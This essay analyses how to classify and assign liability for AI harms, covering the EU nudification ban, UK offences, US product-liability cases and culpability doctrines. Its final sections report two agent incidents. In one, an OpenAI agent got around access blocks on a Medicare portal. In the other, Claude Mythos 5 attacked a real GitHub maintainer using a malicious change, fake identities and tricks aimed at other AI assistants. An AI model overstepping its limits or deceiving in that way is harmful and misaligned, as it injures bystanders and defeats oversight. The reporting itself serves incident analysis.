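The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" in Article 5(1a) protects many base developers. If a general model produces nude images only after somebody retrains it, the base developer has a good defence. According to Koever, a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, had asked for this in April. Its *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) argues that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would endanger open-source AI.

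This is fair to the base developer, but two cases are unclear. In the first, one person makes a small add-on that removes a model's restrictions, and thousands of others load it with a click. Making the add-on may count as a significant modification, but loading it hardly seems to. A court would have to decide whether the base developer should have foreseen the add-on. In the second, someone adapts a model and publishes only its weights. The ban applies to AI *systems*, and under the AI Act a model is not a system until somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The person who adapted the model might therefore argue that the responsible provider is whoever built an app around it.

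When harm begins with an adapted open model, the EU ban on AI nudification apps mostly stops it one or two steps later, at the app. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the ban, described it differently, saying, "Now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with the same handover for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the tool's provider in place of the chatbot's developer.

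Under the amended article, the original developer must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties are sensible for an honest recruitment firm, which needs the information, but they have little bearing on a nudify app, which is illegal regardless of its documentation.

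### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most companies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million for inadequate safeguards, while a nudify business that takes in €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000. The lower cap protects honest start-ups, but it also means the fine may be a fairly minor cost for a small company that set out to do harm. In those cases, criminal charges and orders to withdraw the product are likely to matter more.

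The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This helps against a large foreign company with European offices, but much less against a shell company in Hong Kong.

National authorities do most of the enforcing. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act duties, according to Koever. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

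The Commission itself supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. For these systems, the regulation makes the platform's own DSA risk assessment the starting point. That would have been a poor starting point for X, because the reports contained no assessment of Grok.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban as much as it needed to enforce the DSA. Her argument is strong for Grok, because X already had a duty to assess risks, but weaker for a small nudify site, which is not a very large platform and has no such duty. AlgorithmWatch argues in favour of the ban that the DSA mainly deals with how images spread, while the ban covers the tools that make them.

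### British offences for making and adapting tools

Britain has created criminal offences based on what a tool is for. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused had made or supplied the tool for that use. This could cover a developer who disguises a nudify app as a language course and never admits its purpose.

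The accused has a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. The word "thing" covers programs, services and information in electronic form. The offence could therefore apply to someone who adapts a model and publishes only its weights, though the EU ban may not. Companies that store such files for users are not liable until they know what the files are, but must then promptly remove them or disable access.

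The offence is limited because, as the solicitor Helen Holder explains, a "purported intimate image" must appear to show an adult. If the classmate in the photograph is 14, prosecutors would need a different law. They can already prosecute the pupil, because making AI-generated abuse images of children is illegal in Britain. Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers the tool itself. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "for use for creating" such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That section had not come into force by late July 2026.

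The government's factsheet says that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording supports this for a company that releases a general model, because the company didn't make it for that use. But neither offence clearly applies to a general developer that neglects its safeguards. A prosecutor might argue that a chatbot is "for use" as a generator of fake nudes if it has a mode for sexual images and accepts photographs of real people. The developer would reply that most people use it for something else. The EU ban avoids this argument because it covers foreseeable results as well as purpose.

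### Betamax, Grokster and tools with lawful uses

American courts faced a similar problem in copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorders to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that merely selling a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" did not make a company liable, even if the company knew, as Sony did, that some buyers would break the law. Betamax met this test because many people recorded programmes only to watch them later, which the Court considered lawful.

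*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally. The software also had lawful uses, but the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim in its words or actions. Grokster and its co-defendant StreamCast had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for illegal copying. Their advertising revenue rose as people used the software more, and they hadn't tried to develop filters. But the Court added that a failure to filter would not by itself make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses.

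The EU's first test, intended purpose, is close to Grokster. The second goes much further, because a provider can break the ban through poor safeguards alone. Under the American approach, somebody suing over Grok's images would need evidence that xAI had promoted the undressing of real people, whereas under the EU's second test they would only have to show that the result was foreseeable and reproducible and that the safeguards were inadequate.

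Copyright cases don't decide how courts should treat fake nudes, and the harm to the victim is of a different kind. A factual difference between Sony and xAI also supports the stricter European rule. Sony's contact with its customers ended when it sold them the machine, whereas xAI runs Grok on its own computers, receives every request, and can change the product overnight. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to Sony's position. The regulation allows for this difference, because under recital 12 what a provider should do about misuse depends partly on how it has released the system. A provider that keeps control might be expected to track and report misuse.

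### Whether "reasonable and adequate" is too vague

A developer may reasonably complain that it can't tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. If people make a million attempts to undress real people with an image tool, and its filters stop 99.9% of the attempts, a thousand fake nudes still get through. The regulation requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" this, but gives no acceptable failure rate. With large fines at stake, a cautious developer might block all nudity, including medical illustrations and art, and a small open-source developer might not release its model at all.

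Recital 12 lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material, including when users get around them in foreseeable ways. "Sufficiently" is nearly as vague as "adequate", but the comparison with other developers is useful because a company should know it has a problem if its tool accepts requests that its main competitors refuse.

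A precise rule would probably be worse than a flexible one. AlgorithmWatch points out that no developer can guarantee that users will never bypass its safeguards, so a rule that demanded perfection would ban every capable image generator. A fixed list of required filters would soon be out of date, and a developer could install them all without checking whether they worked. AlgorithmWatch also prefers a flexible rule, which would require providers to have strict safeguards and test them regularly, and would hold them liable only if those safeguards were inadequate. Britain's "all reasonable steps" standard, under which people can go to prison, is no more exact.

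The vagueness is most troublesome when even the best available safeguards are poor. Koever cites a report from October 2026 in which researchers easily tricked new models from OpenAI and Google into making nudes. A smaller developer that copied those companies' methods would match the state of the art but might still not reduce the risk sufficiently. It is unclear whether regulators would find the whole industry in breach or accept the common standard as good enough.

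The Commission could settle some of this in its guidelines. It published a draft on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The most useful addition would be a few worked examples showing how many attempts testers made, how many succeeded, and whether the safeguards were adequate.

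## Intended, foreseen and careless harm

A regulator can enforce the EU's nudification ban against a developer with weak safeguards without proving that the developer intended harm. The six-mechanism scheme depends much more on intention, though Hoffmann concedes that intention is a spectrum. Some harm is unforeseeable and some is obviously deliberate, but much falls in between, where a company failed to consider its system's effects or recklessly ignored ones that were easy to foresee. Since outsiders rarely know how a company made its decisions, she treats these cases as unintentional.

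### Treating doubtful cases as unintended

Assuming that harm was unintended is a reasonable default for a study based mostly on press reports, because saying that a named company meant to hurt people is a serious accusation. The opposite default would misclassify many badly planned products as harm by design.

But the default groups companies that could not have known their system would hurt anyone with companies that read the complaints and carried on. Better forecasting might help the first kind, but the second already has the information and needs a reason to act on it. Hoffmann writes that unintentional harm is more complex to mitigate, partly because no motivated attacker or user can be identified as its source. That is true of unforeseeable accidents, but a company that ignored a warning is often easier to identify than a hacker, and much easier to hold accountable.

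The default also favours companies that keep no records, because a firm that writes down its worries about a product creates evidence against itself. A firm that never asks whether its product could cause harm stays in the unintentional group. This matters little while the labels appear only in research, but it would become important if regulators based penalties on them.

A third option is to record the intention as unknown. Hoffmann does something similar when she can't tell harm by design from misuse, and reports those incidents separately. She does not report how many incidents she classified as unintentional only by default, so it is hard to tell how much the default contributes to her finding that most incidents are unintentional.

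### Four levels of culpability

Criminal lawyers have long needed finer distinctions than intended and unintended. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, has four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

Suppose a health insurer builds software to check claims for missing documents, and closes a claim if the patient does not send them within 14 days. The software is accurate, but seriously ill patients often miss the deadline, so the insurer closes valid claims. At launch, this looks like integration harm.

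| Level | The Code's test for a harmful result | What the insurer's managers might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Chose 14 days because they wanted ill patients to lose valid claims |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Read an audit showing that about 100 valid claims a month are lost this way, and kept the deadline |
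| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Heard from a nurse that ill patients might miss the deadline, and launched without checking |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never considered whether someone in hospital could find the documents |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. An ordinary oversight therefore meets none of the four levels, though it may still support a civil lawsuit.

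The software is the same in every row, but the managers could be negligent at launch in January, reckless after a warning in March and acting with knowledge after an audit in June. A record that describes only the launch would miss this change. It would be more useful to record when the owner learned of the harm and what it did next. A lawsuit or a leaked email can sometimes establish both, even when nobody can prove that the owner intended the harm.

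Knowledge is a difficult standard for any system that affects millions of people. The managers know that about 100 patients will lose money next month, but not which ones. A highway authority that opens a busy road also knows that somebody will eventually die on it, but few people would call its engineers wrongdoers if they had made the road reasonably safe. Under the Code, whether the risk was justified is part of the definition of recklessness, but for knowledge it is left to separate defences. Anyone who uses the four levels for incident records should therefore also consider how easily the owner could have avoided the harm, which the insurer could have done simply by allowing 60 days.

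The Code's tests were also written for individuals. In a company, the nurse may know about the patients, an analyst may have the audit, and a manager who has heard from neither may set the deadline. American courts disagree about whether they can combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company.

### When integration harm becomes harm by design

Hoffmann describes integration harm as "an unintended side effect rather than a stated goal". By that description, the harm still counts as integration harm after the insurer's audit, because the managers have not made it a goal. This seems too lenient, since after June they are choosing every month to let about 100 patients go unpaid.

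A better test is whether the harm helps the insurer get what it wants. Suppose the software saves money because the insurer needs fewer clerks. The insurer would still save those wages if every patient met the deadline, so the harm is a side effect, even though the managers know about it. But suppose the finance department expects the 100 lost claims, at $5,000 each, to save $500,000 a month. That plan would fail if every patient met the deadline. Because the plan depends on the harm, "integration harm" is no longer an accurate label.

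Whether the harm is by design depends on who built the software. If the insurer built it, the harm is by design, because the developer now wants it. If a vendor sold it as a legitimate tool for checking documents, the harm is misuse in Hoffmann's sense, because the insurer is using someone else's product to do harm against the vendor's wishes. Integration harm can therefore become harm by design or misuse without any change to the code.

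Hoffmann's view that Starbucks probably meant no hardship concerns only the company's purpose when it launched the tool. Judging intention alone leaves out what managers knew once the tool was running, and whether they could have offered steadier hours at a reasonable cost.

### Double effect and the problem of closeness

Philosophers draw a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when causing it on purpose would be wrong. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people nearby will die. Another kills the same number of civilians to terrify the survivors into surrender. Many people think the second pilot does something worse.

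The doctrine usually has four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must aim only at the good effect, the harm must not be the means of achieving it, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. A company therefore cannot justify a harm just by calling it a side effect. An insurer that saves money only on clerks' wages might meet the conditions about aims and means. But it would probably fail the last one, because a modest saving on wages does not justify leaving sick people unpaid when a longer deadline would prevent it.

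The main objection to distinguishing intended from foreseen harm is that people can describe their aims so narrowly that almost no harm counts as intended. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Philippa Foot, 1967) gives the example of cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They could blow him up with a stick of dynamite, then say that they only meant to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. This is absurd, because blowing someone up is too close to killing him. But philosophers have not agreed on how close an act must be to a harm for the harm to count as intended.

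The insurer's finance department could try the same excuse, saying that it wanted to keep the money and merely foresaw that patients would go without. But if the test is whether the plan depends on the harm, the unpaid claims are intended, because the insurer can keep the money only if patients do not receive what it owes them. If a patient then becomes sicker because she can't pay for treatment, that further harm is still a side effect on this test, since the insurer would save just as much if she recovered.

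Other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, think the doctrine puts too much weight on intention. In their view, we can learn a lot about people from their intentions, but those intentions don't usually determine whether an act is permissible. This caution is useful for preventing AI harm, because the patients need a longer deadline whether the managers are greedy or careless.

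### Knobe's experiment

The ordinary word "intentional" creates another difficulty for people who label incidents. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

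In both versions the chairman knows about the side effect and does not care. Yet 82% of people who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill, which moves them either into or out of the line of fire. The result has held up well, including in Many Labs 2, a large 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments and found a strong effect.

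Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe thought that people's moral judgements affect how they apply the concept of intentional action. Others think that readers stretch the word "intentional" because they want to blame the chairman. The experiment also doesn't show which group of readers is mistaken. Under the Model Penal Code, the chairman who harms the environment acts with knowledge but not with purpose, so whether the 82% of readers who called the harm intentional were wrong depends on whether "intentional" includes knowledge.

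Annotators of AI incidents are always in the position of the people who read about the harm, because incident databases don't include beneficial side effects. If annotators rely on the everyday meaning of "intentional", they will probably label more known side effects as intentional than Hoffmann's standard allows. Her default pushes in the other direction, which may be one of its unnoticed advantages, but it corrects the error only if annotators apply it as readily to harm that shocks them as to harm that does not.

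Training may not remove the bias. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave professional judges similar stories in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, and found that the judges were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was worse. A database could reduce the problem by asking annotators what the company knew, when it knew it and whether the harm served its plan, without using the word "intentional". Nobody seems to have tested whether this would make annotators of AI incidents more consistent, though testing it would take fairly little effort.

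### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

Many American civil cases do not address intention, at least at first. A person injured by a product can sue its maker under state law for a manufacturing defect, a defective design or inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect affects only units made incorrectly, such as a car with a cracked brake pipe. A design defect affects every unit, even those made as planned, so a product that works as its maker intended can still be defective.

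The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Florida applies both tests based on what was known and possible when the maker built the product.

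Foreseeable use includes some misuse. Kitchen chairs are made for sitting, but people also stand on them to change light bulbs, and a chair that collapses under someone doing so may be defective. Its maker would have a much better defence if the chair had failed during a use that was hard to foresee. The EU's test of reasonably foreseeable misuse follows the same idea.

In Hoffmann's scheme, misuse requires a user who intends harm. In a product liability case, the user may instead be careless or confused, and may even be the person who gets hurt. A company that proves misuse may still be liable if it should have foreseen it.

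How far these rules apply to chatbots is also unsettled, because product liability developed around physical goods and a chatbot's output is mostly words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in May 2025 insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction helps claimants, but it is hard to apply when the complaint is about how a model talks.

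### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that he first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and gradually came to confide in it, and that it later validated his plans to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages.

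If that is right, the allegation about monitoring is especially important, because it concerns what OpenAI could have known about this particular user, not just about teenagers in general. But an automated flag does not prove that any employee read it, so the family would still need to show who, if anyone, saw the flags, or that a reasonably designed system would have acted on them automatically.

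OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to an article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

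The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

This would not be misuse in Hoffmann's sense, because Adam was not trying to hurt anyone else. OpenAI's defence concerns breaches of its terms of service and what it could foresee. The argument from the terms looks like the weaker of the two, because a rule against asking about self-harm suggests that the company expected some people to ask. OpenAI's argument about causation is harder to dismiss, since Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's repeated referrals to help bear on whether a different design would have saved him.

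Neither account appears to have been tested at trial yet. Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California are now part of one coordinated proceeding, which was still expected to take in new cases in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is closer to Hoffmann's idea of misuse, because the gunman meant to do harm. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Even if the shooting counts as misuse, the court still has to consider what OpenAI could foresee and what it was obliged to do.

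### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that the company told consumers, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

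The suits rely on consumer protection law, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This shifts attention from what a user did with the chatbot to what the company said about it. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, a teenager's breach of the terms of service is a weak defense. The states would still have to prove that the statements were misleading, which is harder for a general promise to take safety seriously than for a specific claim about what a filter blocks.

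The complaints describe several degrees of fault. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary, they allege that whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI gave it reason to know of the dangers, but it rushed out one model after another without enough testing. That is roughly an allegation of recklessness. The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is an allegation of purpose. But the alleged purpose is to keep people using ChatGPT, not to make them delusional. If a court accepted all of this, dependence would be intended and delusions would be a side effect that the company had reason to expect, a difference that a single label for the company's intention would hide.

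The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would work with the states on industry-wide policies.

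Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product. Nine state courts may therefore each consider many of the same claims and reach different conclusions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a developer and a careless user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

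McGee's conduct was dangerous. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the speed limit was 45 mph, that he had pressed the accelerator himself, and that Tesla's instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot on this kind of road. The car switched Autopilot off if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the same journey.

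Those strikeouts are also among the best evidence against Tesla. They show that the car had repeatedly detected this misuse, and that a driver could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not built for and arguably did too little to keep drivers attentive. An expert for the claimants said that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this too speculative.

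On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find intentional misconduct or gross negligence, both defined in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure people, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence meant conduct so careless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety. Neither definition requires Tesla to have wanted a crash. The insurer that reads its audit and keeps the 14-day deadline might well have committed "intentional" misconduct under Florida law, though the harm could still be unintentional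 in Hoffmann's scheme.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026)). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and in July several groups filed briefs supporting the company.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that a reasonably safe car does not become unsafe because a reckless driver can misuse it. They say the claimants wanted three features that were not standard in 2019: software to limit where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Such braking might also have made cars stop for imaginary dangers and caused other collisions. The argument is fair for braking but much less convincing for a longer lockout, which would have needed no new sensor. It also doesn't show that Tesla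 couldn't foresee the misuse, because the car was already keeping a count of it.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* quotes their request to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. The punitive award is about one and a half times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but nearly five times Tesla's $43 million share. If "net" means that share, the limit would be roughly $128 million.

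James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general behind this request, had sued OpenAI five weeks earlier over an allegedly defective product. A state can consistently support product liability and oppose very large punitive awards, but his office asked the court to reverse the whole verdict, not only the punitive part.

### One label or shares of responsibility

Any single label for the Key Largo crash in an incident database would mislead. "Misuse" would suggest that the driver meant to hurt someone. "AI failure" would leave out the dropped phone, and "failure of human oversight" would put most of the attention on McGee. A manufacturer can be partly responsible even for a driver's failure to watch the road. Hoffmann cites findings by the US road safety regulator that manufacturers' design choices help make drivers complacent, and that in many crashes Autopilot handed back control less than a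 second before impact.

Hoffmann's scheme allows recording both an AI failure and a failure of oversight, which would be much better than using one label but wouldn't show how much each contributed. The jury's percentages do show this, and they make it possible to hold Tesla partly responsible without treating McGee as blameless.

The trial also separated each party's share of responsibility from how badly it behaved. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive award partly because the jury found McGee mainly responsible. But a party with a smaller share of responsibility can still have behaved worse. If a mechanic knowingly sends out a car with weak brakes and its driver then speeds through a red light, a jury could reasonably give the driver the larger share and still think the mechanic deserves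 punishment. The appeal may decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages.

The 33% figure is imprecise because it is one jury's judgement, and another jury with the same evidence might have chosen 20% or 50%. Tesla also cannot tell from it which change would have prevented the crash.

Incident editors would have even less evidence than a court, which can order a company to hand over its records. Even that almost failed here. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. An editor who works mainly from news reports could not responsibly assign each party a percentage of the fault, but could list what each party did, what it reportedly knew at the time and what it could have changed, and add a court's percentages if there are any.

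## AI agents that do harm nobody asked for

An AI agent works out for itself how to reach a goal it is given, and it may choose a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Only human intent counts in Hoffmann's scheme, so such a case would count as unintended harm, like the cases of the Starbucks scheduling tool and the Arkansas care algorithm. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are useful tests of that classification.

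### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's spending on public medicine as part of the company's internal training and evaluation of its models. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, lets anyone download totals for the public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, on 18 June the agent got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the site.

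OpenAI and the Australian government gave different accounts of what the company's agent did in the Medicare portal. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI and the government both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' personal records.

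The agent needed the open web for its task, and the portal's blocks failed to keep the agent out. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company did not discover the breach until August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure too slow and badly handled. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks did not suit this kind of incident.

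### The UK test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave several models a "capture the flag" exercise that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The task did not include hacking anything outside the simulation.

AISI deliberately tested the agents under permissive conditions. It gave them internet access, its standard practice at the time, and ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across all models.

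In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project owned by a real person with no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The change never became part of the project, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The case is therefore a near miss, but it might still qualify for the database under Atherton and McGregor's rule, because something outside the model kept the malicious code out of the project.

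According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI has since tightened its test environment and monitoring. It also concluded that the model's alignment had contributed to the behaviour. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits people give it.

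### AI failure

"AI failure" is the simplest label for both incidents, because nobody wanted the harm and neither agent behaved as its developer intended. Under that label, the developer would have to find the error and correct the model.

Mythos 5 seemed to have made a factual error. In its written reasoning during the exercise, it described the maintainer as a "persona", a character the test's designers had planted. If this false belief was the cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

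Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it was working from, inserting up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test. Then they let it continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

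Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the model from attacking in 22 of 25 runs. Clear limits therefore help a good deal, but three failures in 25 is still a lot for such a plain instruction. The replays are also evidence against a simple factual error as the cause, because the model could answer correctly about the maintainer and still attack.

AISI then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders.

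| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason its reasoning gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
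| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacles. Developers often fix AI failures by making the model more competent, but doing so could make this kind of harm more common.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high. In 89% of runs, its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

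### Integration harm and misuse

If the cause was excessive access, the incidents look more like integration harm, and the deployer has the most to fix. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without an internet connection, whatever its reasoning. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well.

That is good advice, but it doesn't make "integration harm" the right label. The usual test for integration harm is whether a change in the setting would have prevented it, and every case of a harmful agent passes that test, because any agent would be harmless if it had no access to anything. The label also implies that the software was working as intended, which neither developer believes.

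Cutting off access would also have made the Medicare agent useless, since it was doing research on the web. OpenAI could have set a narrower limit, such as requiring the agent to stop and ask a person whenever a website blocked it.

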